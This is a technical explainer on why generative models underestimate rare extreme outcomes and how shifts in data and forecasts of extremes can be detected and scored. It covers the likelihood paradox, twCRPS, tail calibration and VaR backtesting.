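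Tam and Dunson found the same pattern in experiments. They trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The generated samples matched the centre well but contained no outliers. A VAE failed to train. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American share indices reproduced their correlation, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. These results agree with the theory, but inadequate training could also explain them.

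### Why the limit may not matter at the 1% level

The limit applies as losses grow without bound. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026) acknowledge in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* that it matters little at the quantiles where people usually measure risk, because a moderate *L* is enough there.

The t distribution shows how much is enough. Let *T* be the increasing map that turns a single Gaussian input into the data exactly. Its slope at each point is the ratio of the density of the noise to the density of the data:

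$$T'(z)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(z)}{p(T(z))}$$

For the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the slope of *T* is 1.1 in the centre, 4.5 at the 1% VaR and 11 at a loss of 10. A map could follow *T* until the slope reaches 4.5 and then continue in a straight line.

| Loss greater than | True probability | Map with slope limited to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.54 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 5,000 |
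| 20 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 250 million |
| 30 | 1 in 25,000 | less than 1 in a quadrillion |

The limited map gets the 1% VaR exactly right. Its 1% ES is 6.1 instead of 7.0, which is 13% too low. Many users could tolerate that error, but an insurer who covers only losses above 20 would find the model useless. If a trained model gets the 1% VaR badly wrong on data like these, the Lipschitz limit is an unlikely explanation unless training has kept *L* very small.

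### The cost of stretching across a gap

The formula for the slope also implies that the map is steep wherever data are sparse between two denser regions. Suppose that disasters have a probability of 1% and form a separate cluster, 10 units away from ordinary outcomes, with only 0.01% of outcomes in the gap. That 0.01% corresponds to an interval of Gaussian noise about 0.004 wide, near 2.33. The map has to stretch this interval over 10 units, so its average slope there is about 2,700.

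Such a steep map makes the risk estimate sensitive to small errors in training. If training puts the steep part at 2.23 instead of 2.33, the model's probability of disaster is 1.3% instead of 1%. If *L* is too small for the jump, the model has to put too much probability in the gap or leave out some of the disasters.

*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves that this trade-off exists for GANs and VAEs. Their error has a lower bound that depends on *L* and the distance between the clusters, so limiting *L* to stabilise training makes separate clusters harder to fit. The diffusion models tested in the paper did not have this problem, perhaps because many small steps can add up to a large stretch.

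Engel and colleagues calculate how steep the map from noise to returns must be for simulated share returns that are small on most days and occasionally jump. They chose the parameters to match the moments of returns on S&P 500 shares. In the trough between ordinary days and jumps, the slope must be 18 standard deviations of the return per unit of noise, more than 6,000 times the slope in the centre. In their most extreme version, it must be 112. The trough is on the side of losses, where an error does the most harm to a risk estimate.

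These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for real returns. In the simulation, a share typically moves by about 0.006% on a day without a jump, far less than real shares do, and larger everyday moves would fill much of the trough. The general bound also weakens as the number of dimensions *d* grows, because it depends only on the *d*-th root of the density ratio. For a ratio of one million, the bound guarantees a slope of one million in one dimension but a stretch of only about 4 in ten dimensions.

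In their tests, some generators stretched too little and produced too few extremes, while others produced far too many and varied widely between training runs. A heavy-tailed base distribution reduces the stretching needed in the far tail. However, *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) warns that such a base can make training unstable, and *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) finds that heavy-tailed noise does not guarantee better samples.

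### What training rewards

Training fits the bulk of the distribution, and rare events have little influence on the result, so a network that could represent the tail may still not learn it. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, argue that lack of expressive power is not the main obstacle to learning the tail.

Maximum-likelihood training only weakly penalises errors in the probabilities of rare events. Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.1% and a model gives it 0.05%, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outcomes correct. The average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0002 per observation. Misplacing the mean of a normal distribution by 2% of a standard deviation lowers it by the same amount, though hardly any user would care about that error. Doubling the modelled frequency of disasters to its correct value therefore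 improves the training objective no more than a trivial adjustment to the centre of the distribution.

A GAN can omit a rare event with little increase in the generator's loss. Under the original GAN objective with a perfect discriminator, leaving out an event with 0.1% probability adds about 0.0007 to the loss, whereas a generator whose samples never resemble the data has a loss 1.4 above the minimum. The small increase helps explain why GANs drop rare modes.

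Maximum likelihood training penalises a model much more severely than GAN training does for missing part of the data. If the model gives zero probability to a single training example, the log-likelihood is minus infinity. Models trained this way should therefore cover more of the distribution, and Lafon and colleagues cite studies in which such models capture its spread better than GANs do.

A model with wide coverage can still be inaccurate. If it cannot reproduce the true shape, it has to spread its probability so that no observed outcome becomes too improbable. For example, the normal distribution that maximises the expected likelihood for the t distribution above has the same mean and variance. It overstates the risk of moderately bad outcomes, giving values more than 3 from the centre a probability of 8.3% instead of 5.8%. But it almost rules out the worst outcomes, giving values more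 than 10 from the centre a probability of 1 in 130 million instead of 1 in 470.

### Joint extremes

Many risks depend on several extremes occurring at once, such as floods in neighbouring towns or crashes across markets. A model can get the distribution of each loss right and still misjudge how often large losses occur together. Engelke and colleagues stress that dependence in the tail can differ from dependence in the bulk of the distribution, so a model that has learned how typical losses are related may still be wrong about extreme ones.

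If two losses follow a joint t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the second is extreme when the first is tends to 31% as the threshold for "extreme" rises. If the losses are jointly normal with the same correlation, this chance tends to zero. A model of the t-distributed losses that gets each tail right but assumes normal dependence would therefore greatly underestimate the risk that both are extreme together.

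Heavy-tailed inputs do not solve this problem. Lafon and colleagues study networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and *n* independent heavy-tailed inputs. They prove that the most extreme outputs concentrate along at most *n* directions. This happens because the network is piecewise linear and an extreme output almost always comes from one very large input while the others stay moderate. When that input is large enough, the output is roughly the input times a fixed vector.

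In a flood model, the direction is the relative size of the floods in different places. If the model has two inputs, its worst floods might always be either three times as high in one town as in the other, or half as high, with nothing in between. A planner who relied on these samples would miss most combinations of floods that could overwhelm both towns' defences. More inputs allow more directions, and at moderate thresholds the samples still vary around them, so the size of the error depends on how far into the tail the estimate reaches.

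### Why a good average fit does not certify the tail

Jaini and colleagues trained a Real-NVP flow on a two-dimensional t distribution with two degrees of freedom. On 2,500 test points, the average log-likelihoods under the true and fitted distributions were almost equal, at −3.95 and −3.82. But the paper's tail coefficient, which is larger for heavier tails, was 0.81 for the true distribution and 0.15 for both the fitted distribution and the Gaussian base.

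Other measures of overall fit can mislead in the same way. Engel and colleagues trained generators on simulated returns and tested them against real ones. A continuous normalizing flow had the best energy distance, a measure of the difference between two whole distributions, yet its average error in the 1% ES was 63%. Both the model's fit and the difference between simulated and real returns contributed to the error, but the energy distance did not reveal either problem.

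Total variation, the measure in Yu and Yu's theorem, has a similar weakness. If it is 0.001, the model's probability of any event is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth. That error is small for an event with a probability of 5%, but an event with a probability of 0.05% could be missing from the model. Like a KL ball around a heavy-tailed distribution, the theorem places no limit on the error in ES.

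Detecting such an error from the average log-likelihood takes a large test set. In the earlier example, where the model halves the probability of a 0.1% event, the difference in average log-likelihood is 0.0002. With 2,500 test points, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0004, and reducing it to half the difference takes about 50,000 points. Counting the events is more sensitive. In 10,000 observations, ten occur on average, while the model predicts five.

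## Can a generative model recognise that its data have changed?

Software can check for distribution shift by flagging every input whose likelihood under a density model falls below some threshold, but this method fails badly on images. Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994 as a check on neural networks. An input with a very low likelihood under the model probably did not come from the reference distribution. The reasons the method fails on images matter to anyone who hopes to use a risk model to detect when its data are out of date.

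### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model can assign a higher likelihood to images from a different dataset than to new images from the one it was trained on. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 and the house numbers scored 2.39. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave handwritten digits (MNIST) a higher likelihood than clothing.

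An autoregressive model and a VAE had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not help. The problem did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, so a threshold on low likelihood would miss a camera that had frozen on a blank frame.

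Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the failure by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model assigns a higher likelihood to a random familiar image than to a random unfamiliar one. Two flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images of house numbers scored about 6%, whereas guessing gives 50%.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, using its training loss in place of the likelihood. This method detected unfamiliar pictures from a nature dataset reasonably well but failed completely on pictures of textures. The network could often remove noise accurately from textures it had not trained on. A better fit does not guarantee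 better detection either. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, those that assigned higher likelihood to new faces eventually became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### A perfect model can fail too

Suppose that the reference distribution *P* is a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and the deployment distribution *Q* has half the standard deviation. The model has learned *P* perfectly, so its log-likelihood is

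$$\log p(x)=-\frac{1000}{2}\log(2\pi)-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

The average squared length of a sample is 1,000 under *P* and 250 under *Q*. Samples from *Q* therefore score (1,000 − 250)/2 = 375 nats higher on average than the model's own samples from *P* (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The scores of samples from *P* have a standard deviation of only 22 nats, so practically every sample from *Q* scores higher than every sample from *P*. In one dimension, the gap would be 0.375 nats with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the scores would overlap heavily.

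Yet *P* almost never produces a sample like those from *Q*. *P*'s density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that nearly all samples from *P* lie about 31.6 away. Samples from *Q* lie about 15.8 away, and the chance that *P* produces one that close is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a general formula for the gap, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For a model *M* with density *m*,

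$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log m]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

The entropy *H* of a distribution is the average negative log-density of its own samples, and it is larger for more spread-out distributions. In the Gaussian example, the model matches *P* exactly, so KL(*P*‖*M*) is zero. KL(*Q*‖*M*) is 318 nats and the entropy of *Q* is 693 nats lower than that of *P*, so the gap is 318 − 693 = −375 nats.

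The same formula can explain the result for house numbers. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.06 bits per dimension on new ones, while the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.39 on them. If each model's score on its own kind of data is a fair estimate of that data's entropy, house numbers have 1.41 bits per dimension less entropy than CIFAR-10 images, and the mismatch with the CIFAR-10 model adds only 0.33 to their score.

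Over 3,072 pixel values, that small mismatch adds up to about 1,000 bits. The CIFAR-10 model therefore gives the whole region of house-number images a probability of very roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which fits the observation that it never generates one. High density on unfamiliar inputs makes density unreliable as a warning that the data have changed, but it does not necessarily put false outcomes in the samples that plug-in estimates use.

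### What separates the explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for the paradox. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute it to the difference between high density and typical sets. A typical set contains the samples whose average negative log-likelihood is within a small distance ε of the entropy:

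$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)-H(P)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

For a single sample from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this set is a thin shell with a radius of about 31.6. The theory explains how a model can give a high density to inputs it never generates, but not why the mismatch between house numbers and a model of animals and vehicles is so small.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute that part of the failure to local pixel statistics. The flows they studied repeatedly predict some pixels from others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, so the predictions also work on images unlike the training data. When they restricted the capacity of the predicting networks, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. They also trained flows on the outputs of an image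 classifier instead of raw pixels, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 6% to 73%. Those outputs still had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone does not cause the failure.

Kim and Yoon added faint noise to the house numbers, with a standard deviation of around 1% of the pixel range. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 100%, although the images still showed house numbers. The likelihood evidently depends much more on fine-grained randomness than on what an image shows. This result fits both the entropy formula and the pixel explanation, because noise raises the entropy and makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict.

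However, the entropy of the data cannot be the only explanation. For distinguishing clothing from digits, Kirichenko and colleagues report an AUROC of 13% with Glow, while Kim and Yoon report 88% with another flow, ResFlow. Both tests used nearly the same images, apart from resizing and a conversion to three colour channels, so the choice of model probably explains most of the gap.

Another explanation is estimation error, meaning that the model's density is wrong away from the training data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many density models can plausibly fit the same data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any model with a bounded density, another model exists with the same density at every training example and an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other points. Both models give the training data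 the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood cannot choose between them.

The Gaussian example shows that the paradox can occur without estimation error. Averaging five Glow models did not resolve it, which also suggests that random differences between training runs are not the cause, though an error shared by all five could be. A correct ranking does not prove that the densities are right. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that some energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, do give these outliers a lower likelihood, but their densities away from the data can be inaccurate.

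The most general objection is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible change of coordinates can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Suppose that the logarithm of a loss follows a standard normal distribution. Measured in money, a loss of 0.1 has nearly four times the density of a loss of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the loss of 3 has nearly eight times the density of the loss of 0.1. The losses and their probabilities are the same, but a threshold on density would flag different ones. Le Lan and Dinh also show that, under weak conditions, some coordinates make the density uniform, so that no point looks unusual.

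This objection is mathematically true, but it doesn't predict which datasets will cause problems. Entropy and local pixel statistics are more useful for that, and the two explanations are compatible. Lower entropy raises the likelihood of the house numbers, and because pixel statistics are generic, their unfamiliar content lowers it only slightly.

### Tables of data are easier than images

The paradox seems to be rare in tables with a few dozen columns, which risk models in finance and medicine often use. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on the normal records in each of 47 datasets and used its likelihood to find the anomalous ones. Its AUROC averaged 86%, the highest of the 14 methods compared, and fell below 50% on only one dataset. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic,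 because they chose each method's settings to maximise its average score on the same datasets.

They attribute the success to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. When they reduced images from 1,024 independent components to 30, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10) against house numbers rose from 8% to 35%. The result may not carry over to the joint returns of a thousand shares or to a global weather map, which, like images, have many strongly correlated dimensions.

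### Alternatives to a likelihood threshold

Kim and Yoon compared several methods on the same images. This table gives the AUROC for some of them, with the familiar data first in each heading.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 88.0% | 97.9% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 36.3% | 77.0% | 96.9% |
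| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 97.2% | 8.7% |
| Feature similarity | 99.5% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 100.0% |

A typicality test flags data whose likelihood is unusually high or low. The 2019 version computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of new inputs and compares it with the average on the training data. It sets the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out data. The test misses any shift that leaves the average log-likelihood about the same.

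Such a shift can be dangerous. Suppose one coordinate of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian is the loss. Raising its mean by half a standard deviation makes a loss above 3 more than four times as likely, but lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.125 nats, while the log-likelihoods of individual records have a standard deviation of about 22 nats. It takes about 128,000 records to reduce the standard error of the average log-likelihood to half the size of that drop, but only 16 to reduce the standard error of the average loss to half the size of its shift.

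Li and colleagues add that the choice of which property should be typical is arbitrary. A point at the centre of the Gaussian is highly unusual if judged by its distance from the centre, but ordinary if judged by the average of its coordinates.

Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second model of what the unfamiliar data might look like. The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, and by Bayes' rule it determines the probability that an input came from the other distribution. With a good model of house numbers, the ratio would easily separate them from CIFAR-10 images, given the gap of about 1,000 bits. But the user has to know what to look for, and a poorly chosen second model can make detection much worse, as the 8.7% in the table shows.

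Feature-space methods measure how far an input is from the training data in a neural network's internal representation. The excellent results in the table came from a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, so it had information that the other methods lacked. A network keeps only the features that its task requires. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distances to detect dogs. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. Selecting the features that best detected one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds.

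Two-sample tests compare a batch of deployment data directly with a batch of reference data. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a function *k* that measures the similarity of two points:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

Here *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the reference distribution, and *Y* and *Y′* are independent draws from the deployment distribution. The result is large when points resemble their own batch more than the other. To judge whether it is larger than expected by chance, the test shuffles the two batches together many times and recomputes it after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger value, for example, the test reports a shift.

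Kirichenko and colleagues object that batches are rarely all familiar or all unfamiliar in practice. This matters less for a risk estimate, which concerns a population rather than a single input, but a small group of new cases can still go undetected in a large batch. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that classical tests based on cumulative distributions can lose power in high dimensions. It proposes comparing batches by the likelihoods at every node of a layered probability model, instead of by one overall likelihood.

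### From a warning to a new risk estimate

The strength of a warning is a poor guide to the change in risk. When the standard deviation halves in the Gaussian example, a typicality test can detect the shift from a single record, even though the probability of a loss above 3 falls from 1 in 740 to 1 in a billion. The same test barely detects a rise in the mean loss alone, although the risk more than quadruples. Testing the loss, or the inputs that drive it, is therefore more useful than testing the whole input.

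A flag on a single input also doesn't prove that the distribution has changed. Li and colleagues distinguish evidence of a shift from anomalies, which can be rare draws from the original distribution. Removing flagged records before estimating risk can therefore lead to a severe underestimate. If an analyst discards the least likely 1% of records from a standard normal loss distribution, no loss above 2.58 remains, and the estimated probability of a loss above 3 is zero.

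A detected shift is a good reason to stop relying on the plug-in estimate, or to widen the ambiguity set until better data arrive. Reweighting can correct the estimate for a covariate shift if the old and new inputs overlap, but after a concept shift the new risk can be estimated only from new outcomes.

When an event is rare, it takes a long time to collect enough outcomes to detect a change in its probability. Suppose the probability of a disaster has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even someone who knows exactly which change to test for typically needs about 7,700 outcomes before the evidence favours that change by 20 to 1, and by then about 15 disasters have happened.

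## How can forecasts of rare events be scored fairly?

Judging forecasters only on rare, extreme outcomes rewards them for exaggerating the risk. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened, and it is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities.

### The Brier score, CRPS and threshold-weighted CRPS

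The Brier score applies to a single event, such as a loss above a threshold *u*. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{BS}=(p-o)^2$$

If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the score is proper.

The CRPS, which some weather models minimise in training, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

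$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) counts only the thresholds above *u*:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_u(F,y)=\int_{u}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz$$

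*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent method, which raises every value below *u* to *u* in both the forecast and the outcome, then computes the ordinary CRPS.

Suppose an ensemble forecasts losses of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 million, the threshold is 6 million and the actual loss is 7 million.

- **Brier score:** one member in five exceeds 6, so the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.
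- **CRPS:** the members are on average 3.8 from the outcome. Half the average distance between two members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 1.52. The score is 3.8 − 1.52 = 2.28.
- **twCRPS:** the members become 6, 6, 6, 6 and 9, and the outcome stays at 7. The score is 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72.

If the actual loss had been 4 million, the Brier score would have been 0.04 and the twCRPS 0.12. Both are above zero because the member at 9 million was a mild false alarm.

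These formulas penalise an ensemble for having few members, even if those members come from the true distribution. "Fair" versions estimate the score that an unlimited number of draws would get. The fair CRPS and twCRPS leave out each member's distance from itself, which lowers the scores for the 7 million loss to 1.90 and 0.60. The fair Brier score is also 0.60. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) needed this correction because its weather ensembles had between 32 and 64 members.

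### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually starts judging forecasts after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. If people check forecasts only after an extreme event, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict calamity.

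Even an ideal forecaster looks bad under such a check. Suppose the outcome is *Y* = *S* + *N*, where the signal *S* and the noise *N* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster sees the signal but cannot know the noise, so the ideal forecast of the mean is *S*. This forecast is unbiased. For example, when it is 1.5, the outcomes average 1.5.

Now sort the cases by outcome instead. Signal and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given outcome:

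$$\mathbb E[S\mid Y=y]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,y=\frac y2$$

The forecast averages 1.5 when the outcome is 3, and 2 when the outcome is 4. The apparent underprediction therefore grows from 1.5 to 2 even though the forecast is ideal, because the most extreme outcomes tend to be those where the noise was also high. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for fixed forecast information, an ideal mean forecast is on average too low for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never narrows the gap.

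Probabilistic forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in which noise made up two thirds of the variance. They compared a perfect forecast, a forecast that ignored the signal, and an "extremist" that added 2.5 to the mean of the perfect forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | twCRPS above 1.64, all cases |
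|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist wins only in the middle column, which covers the highest 5% of outcomes. Selecting cases by outcome is the same as multiplying the score by a weight of 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others. The best forecast under that rule puts all its probability above the threshold. The twCRPS instead weights thresholds that the analyst sets in advance, and every case counts, including false alarms.

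The size of the effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the noise was small, the perfect forecast still scored best on the selected cases. Weather a few days ahead can be uncertain enough for the effect to matter. Biegert and colleagues object to selecting cases this way when comparing AI and physics-based models, which is an issue in the dispute over record-breaking weather. Grouping the cases by outcome does not avoid the bias either, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), but grouping them by forecast does.

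### A good score can hide a bad tail

Like the average log-likelihood, the CRPS can barely register a disastrous error in the tail. The expected CRPS of a wrong forecast *F* exceeds that of the true distribution *G* by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2dz$$

In one dimension, this is the energy distance up to a constant factor. The table applies it to losses that follow a standard normal distribution. The last two columns give the increase in the expected score relative to the correct forecast.

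| Forecast | 1% ES | Increase in CRPS | Increase in twCRPS above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.67 | none | none |
| Mean too high by 0.05 | 2.72 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% of the probability moved to a loss of 100 | 12.4 | 0.02% | 25% |
| 0.001% of the probability moved to a loss of 10,000 | 12.7 | 0.0002% | 0.3% |

The CRPS ranks these forecasts in the wrong order for anyone who needs the ES. It penalises a trivial error in the mean about seven times as much as an error that more than quadruples the ES. The twCRPS ranks the second and third forecasts correctly, but it barely penalises the last one, which has the worst ES.

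No other score removes the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) extend the proof to combinations of scores in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*.

Small differences in expected score are also hard to detect. For the earlier model that halves the probability of a 0.1% event, detecting the difference takes about 64,000 cases with the Brier score and 50,000 with the log-likelihood.

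Focusing on the tail can make a comparison less sensitive. Lerch and colleagues tested whether scores could distinguish a normal distribution from a t distribution with the same mean and variance. For thresholds far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. When one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the logarithmic score is the better choice in theory, because the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio of the whole sample. The twCRPS is still useful because real forecasts are rarely exactly right and a user may not care about errors in the centre of the distribution.

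### Tail calibration

A more direct check is to compare the number of extreme events with the number that the forecasts implied. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a flood on each of 1,000 days implies ten floods. If 15 occur, the occurrence ratio is 1.5:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes above }u}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding }u}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if this ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises and the severity of the exceedances is also right. To check severity, they take each outcome *y* above the threshold and compute

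$$\frac{F(y)-F(u)}{1-F(u)}$$

For each exceedance, or value above a chosen threshold, we can calculate the forecast probability that an exceedance is no larger than the one that occurred. Over many exceedances, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the extremes are larger than forecast.

Allen and colleagues applied both checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a physics-based ensemble using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail, and fitted both by minimising the CRPS. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light. The extreme value version was far better calibrated in the tail, but its forecasts of severity still showed errors when tested at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm, with p-values of 0.01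 or less. These tests treat the forecasts as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when one storm reaches several stations.

Heat forecasts show a similar discrepancy. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, evaluated three-day forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. A statistical correction improved the CRPS of the European physics-based ensemble by 14%, compared with a 17% improvement for an AI diffusion model. For record-breaking heat, however, the occurrence ratio was 0.72 for the corrected ensemble and about 0.95 for the AI model. The uncorrected ensemble had a ratio of 1.48, so the correction turned a large underestimate of the number of records into a large overestimate.

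An occurrence ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the chance of a large loss is 4% on turbulent days and zero on calm days, and half of all days are turbulent. A model that forecasts a 2% chance every day has a ratio of 1 overall, but 2 on turbulent days. If turbulent days then become three quarters of all days, the overall ratio rises to 1.5. Computing the ratio separately for each kind of day, as Allen and colleagues recommend, would have revealed this weakness before the shift.

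### Backtesting value at risk

Banks check their VaR estimates by counting the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. At the 1% level, a correct model should have 2.5 exceedances in 250 trading days, which is about a year. The Kupiec test asks whether the actual number *x* in *T* days is compatible with the intended probability *p*. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) derives it from the likelihoods of the observed and intended rates:

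$$\mathrm{LR}=2\log\frac{(x/T)^x\,(1-x/T)^{T-x}}{p^x\,(1-p)^{T-x}}$$

At the 5% significance level, the test rejects the model if LR is above 3.84. With 250 days, seven exceedances give an LR of 5.50, so the test rejects the model. Six give 3.56, so the model passes despite having more than twice the expected number of exceedances.

A year of data is too little to judge a model reliably. If the true exceedance probability is 2%, twice the model's forecast, the test rejects the model only 24% of the time. With four years of data, this rises to about 78%. Because the test's cut-off relies on a large-sample approximation, with 250 days it also rejects a correct model 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, mostly because it rejects the model after a year with no exceedances. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) points out that the regulators'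 standard count of exceedances also does not approach a normal distribution if the expected number stays small.

The Basel rules use a "traffic light" version of the count. *Volatility Sensitive Bayesian Estimation of Portfolio VaR and CVaR* (2022) explains that a model with a given number of exceedances is in the green zone if a correct model would have less than a 95% chance of having that many or fewer. For the 1% VaR over 250 days, this allows up to four exceedances. A correct model has five or more, and so leaves the green zone, in about 11% of years.

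Passing a backtest in calm conditions is weak evidence that a model will work in a crisis. In *Backtesting Lambda Value at Risk* (2016), the average number of exceedances of a 1% VaR based on historical returns rose from 3.42 in 2006 to 11.58 in 2008. The Kupiec test would accept three exceedances in a year and firmly reject twelve, but only after the losses had happened.

Five exceedances in one week are more dangerous than five spread over a year, but the Kupiec test gives the same result for both. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) therefore adds Christoffersen's test, which checks whether an exceedance on one day makes another more likely on the next.

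### Why expected shortfall needs a joint score

Counting exceedances cannot validate ES, because the count ignores how large the losses were. Scoring ES directly is impossible without a second number. Consider two situations:

- In the first, the loss is always 10.
- In the second, the loss is 20 with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise zero.

The 1% ES is 10 in both situations. If a coin toss decides which one applies, the loss is 20 with probability 0.25%, 10 with probability 50%, and zero otherwise. The worst 1% of cases then consists of 0.25% at 20 and 0.75% at 10, so the ES is 12.5.

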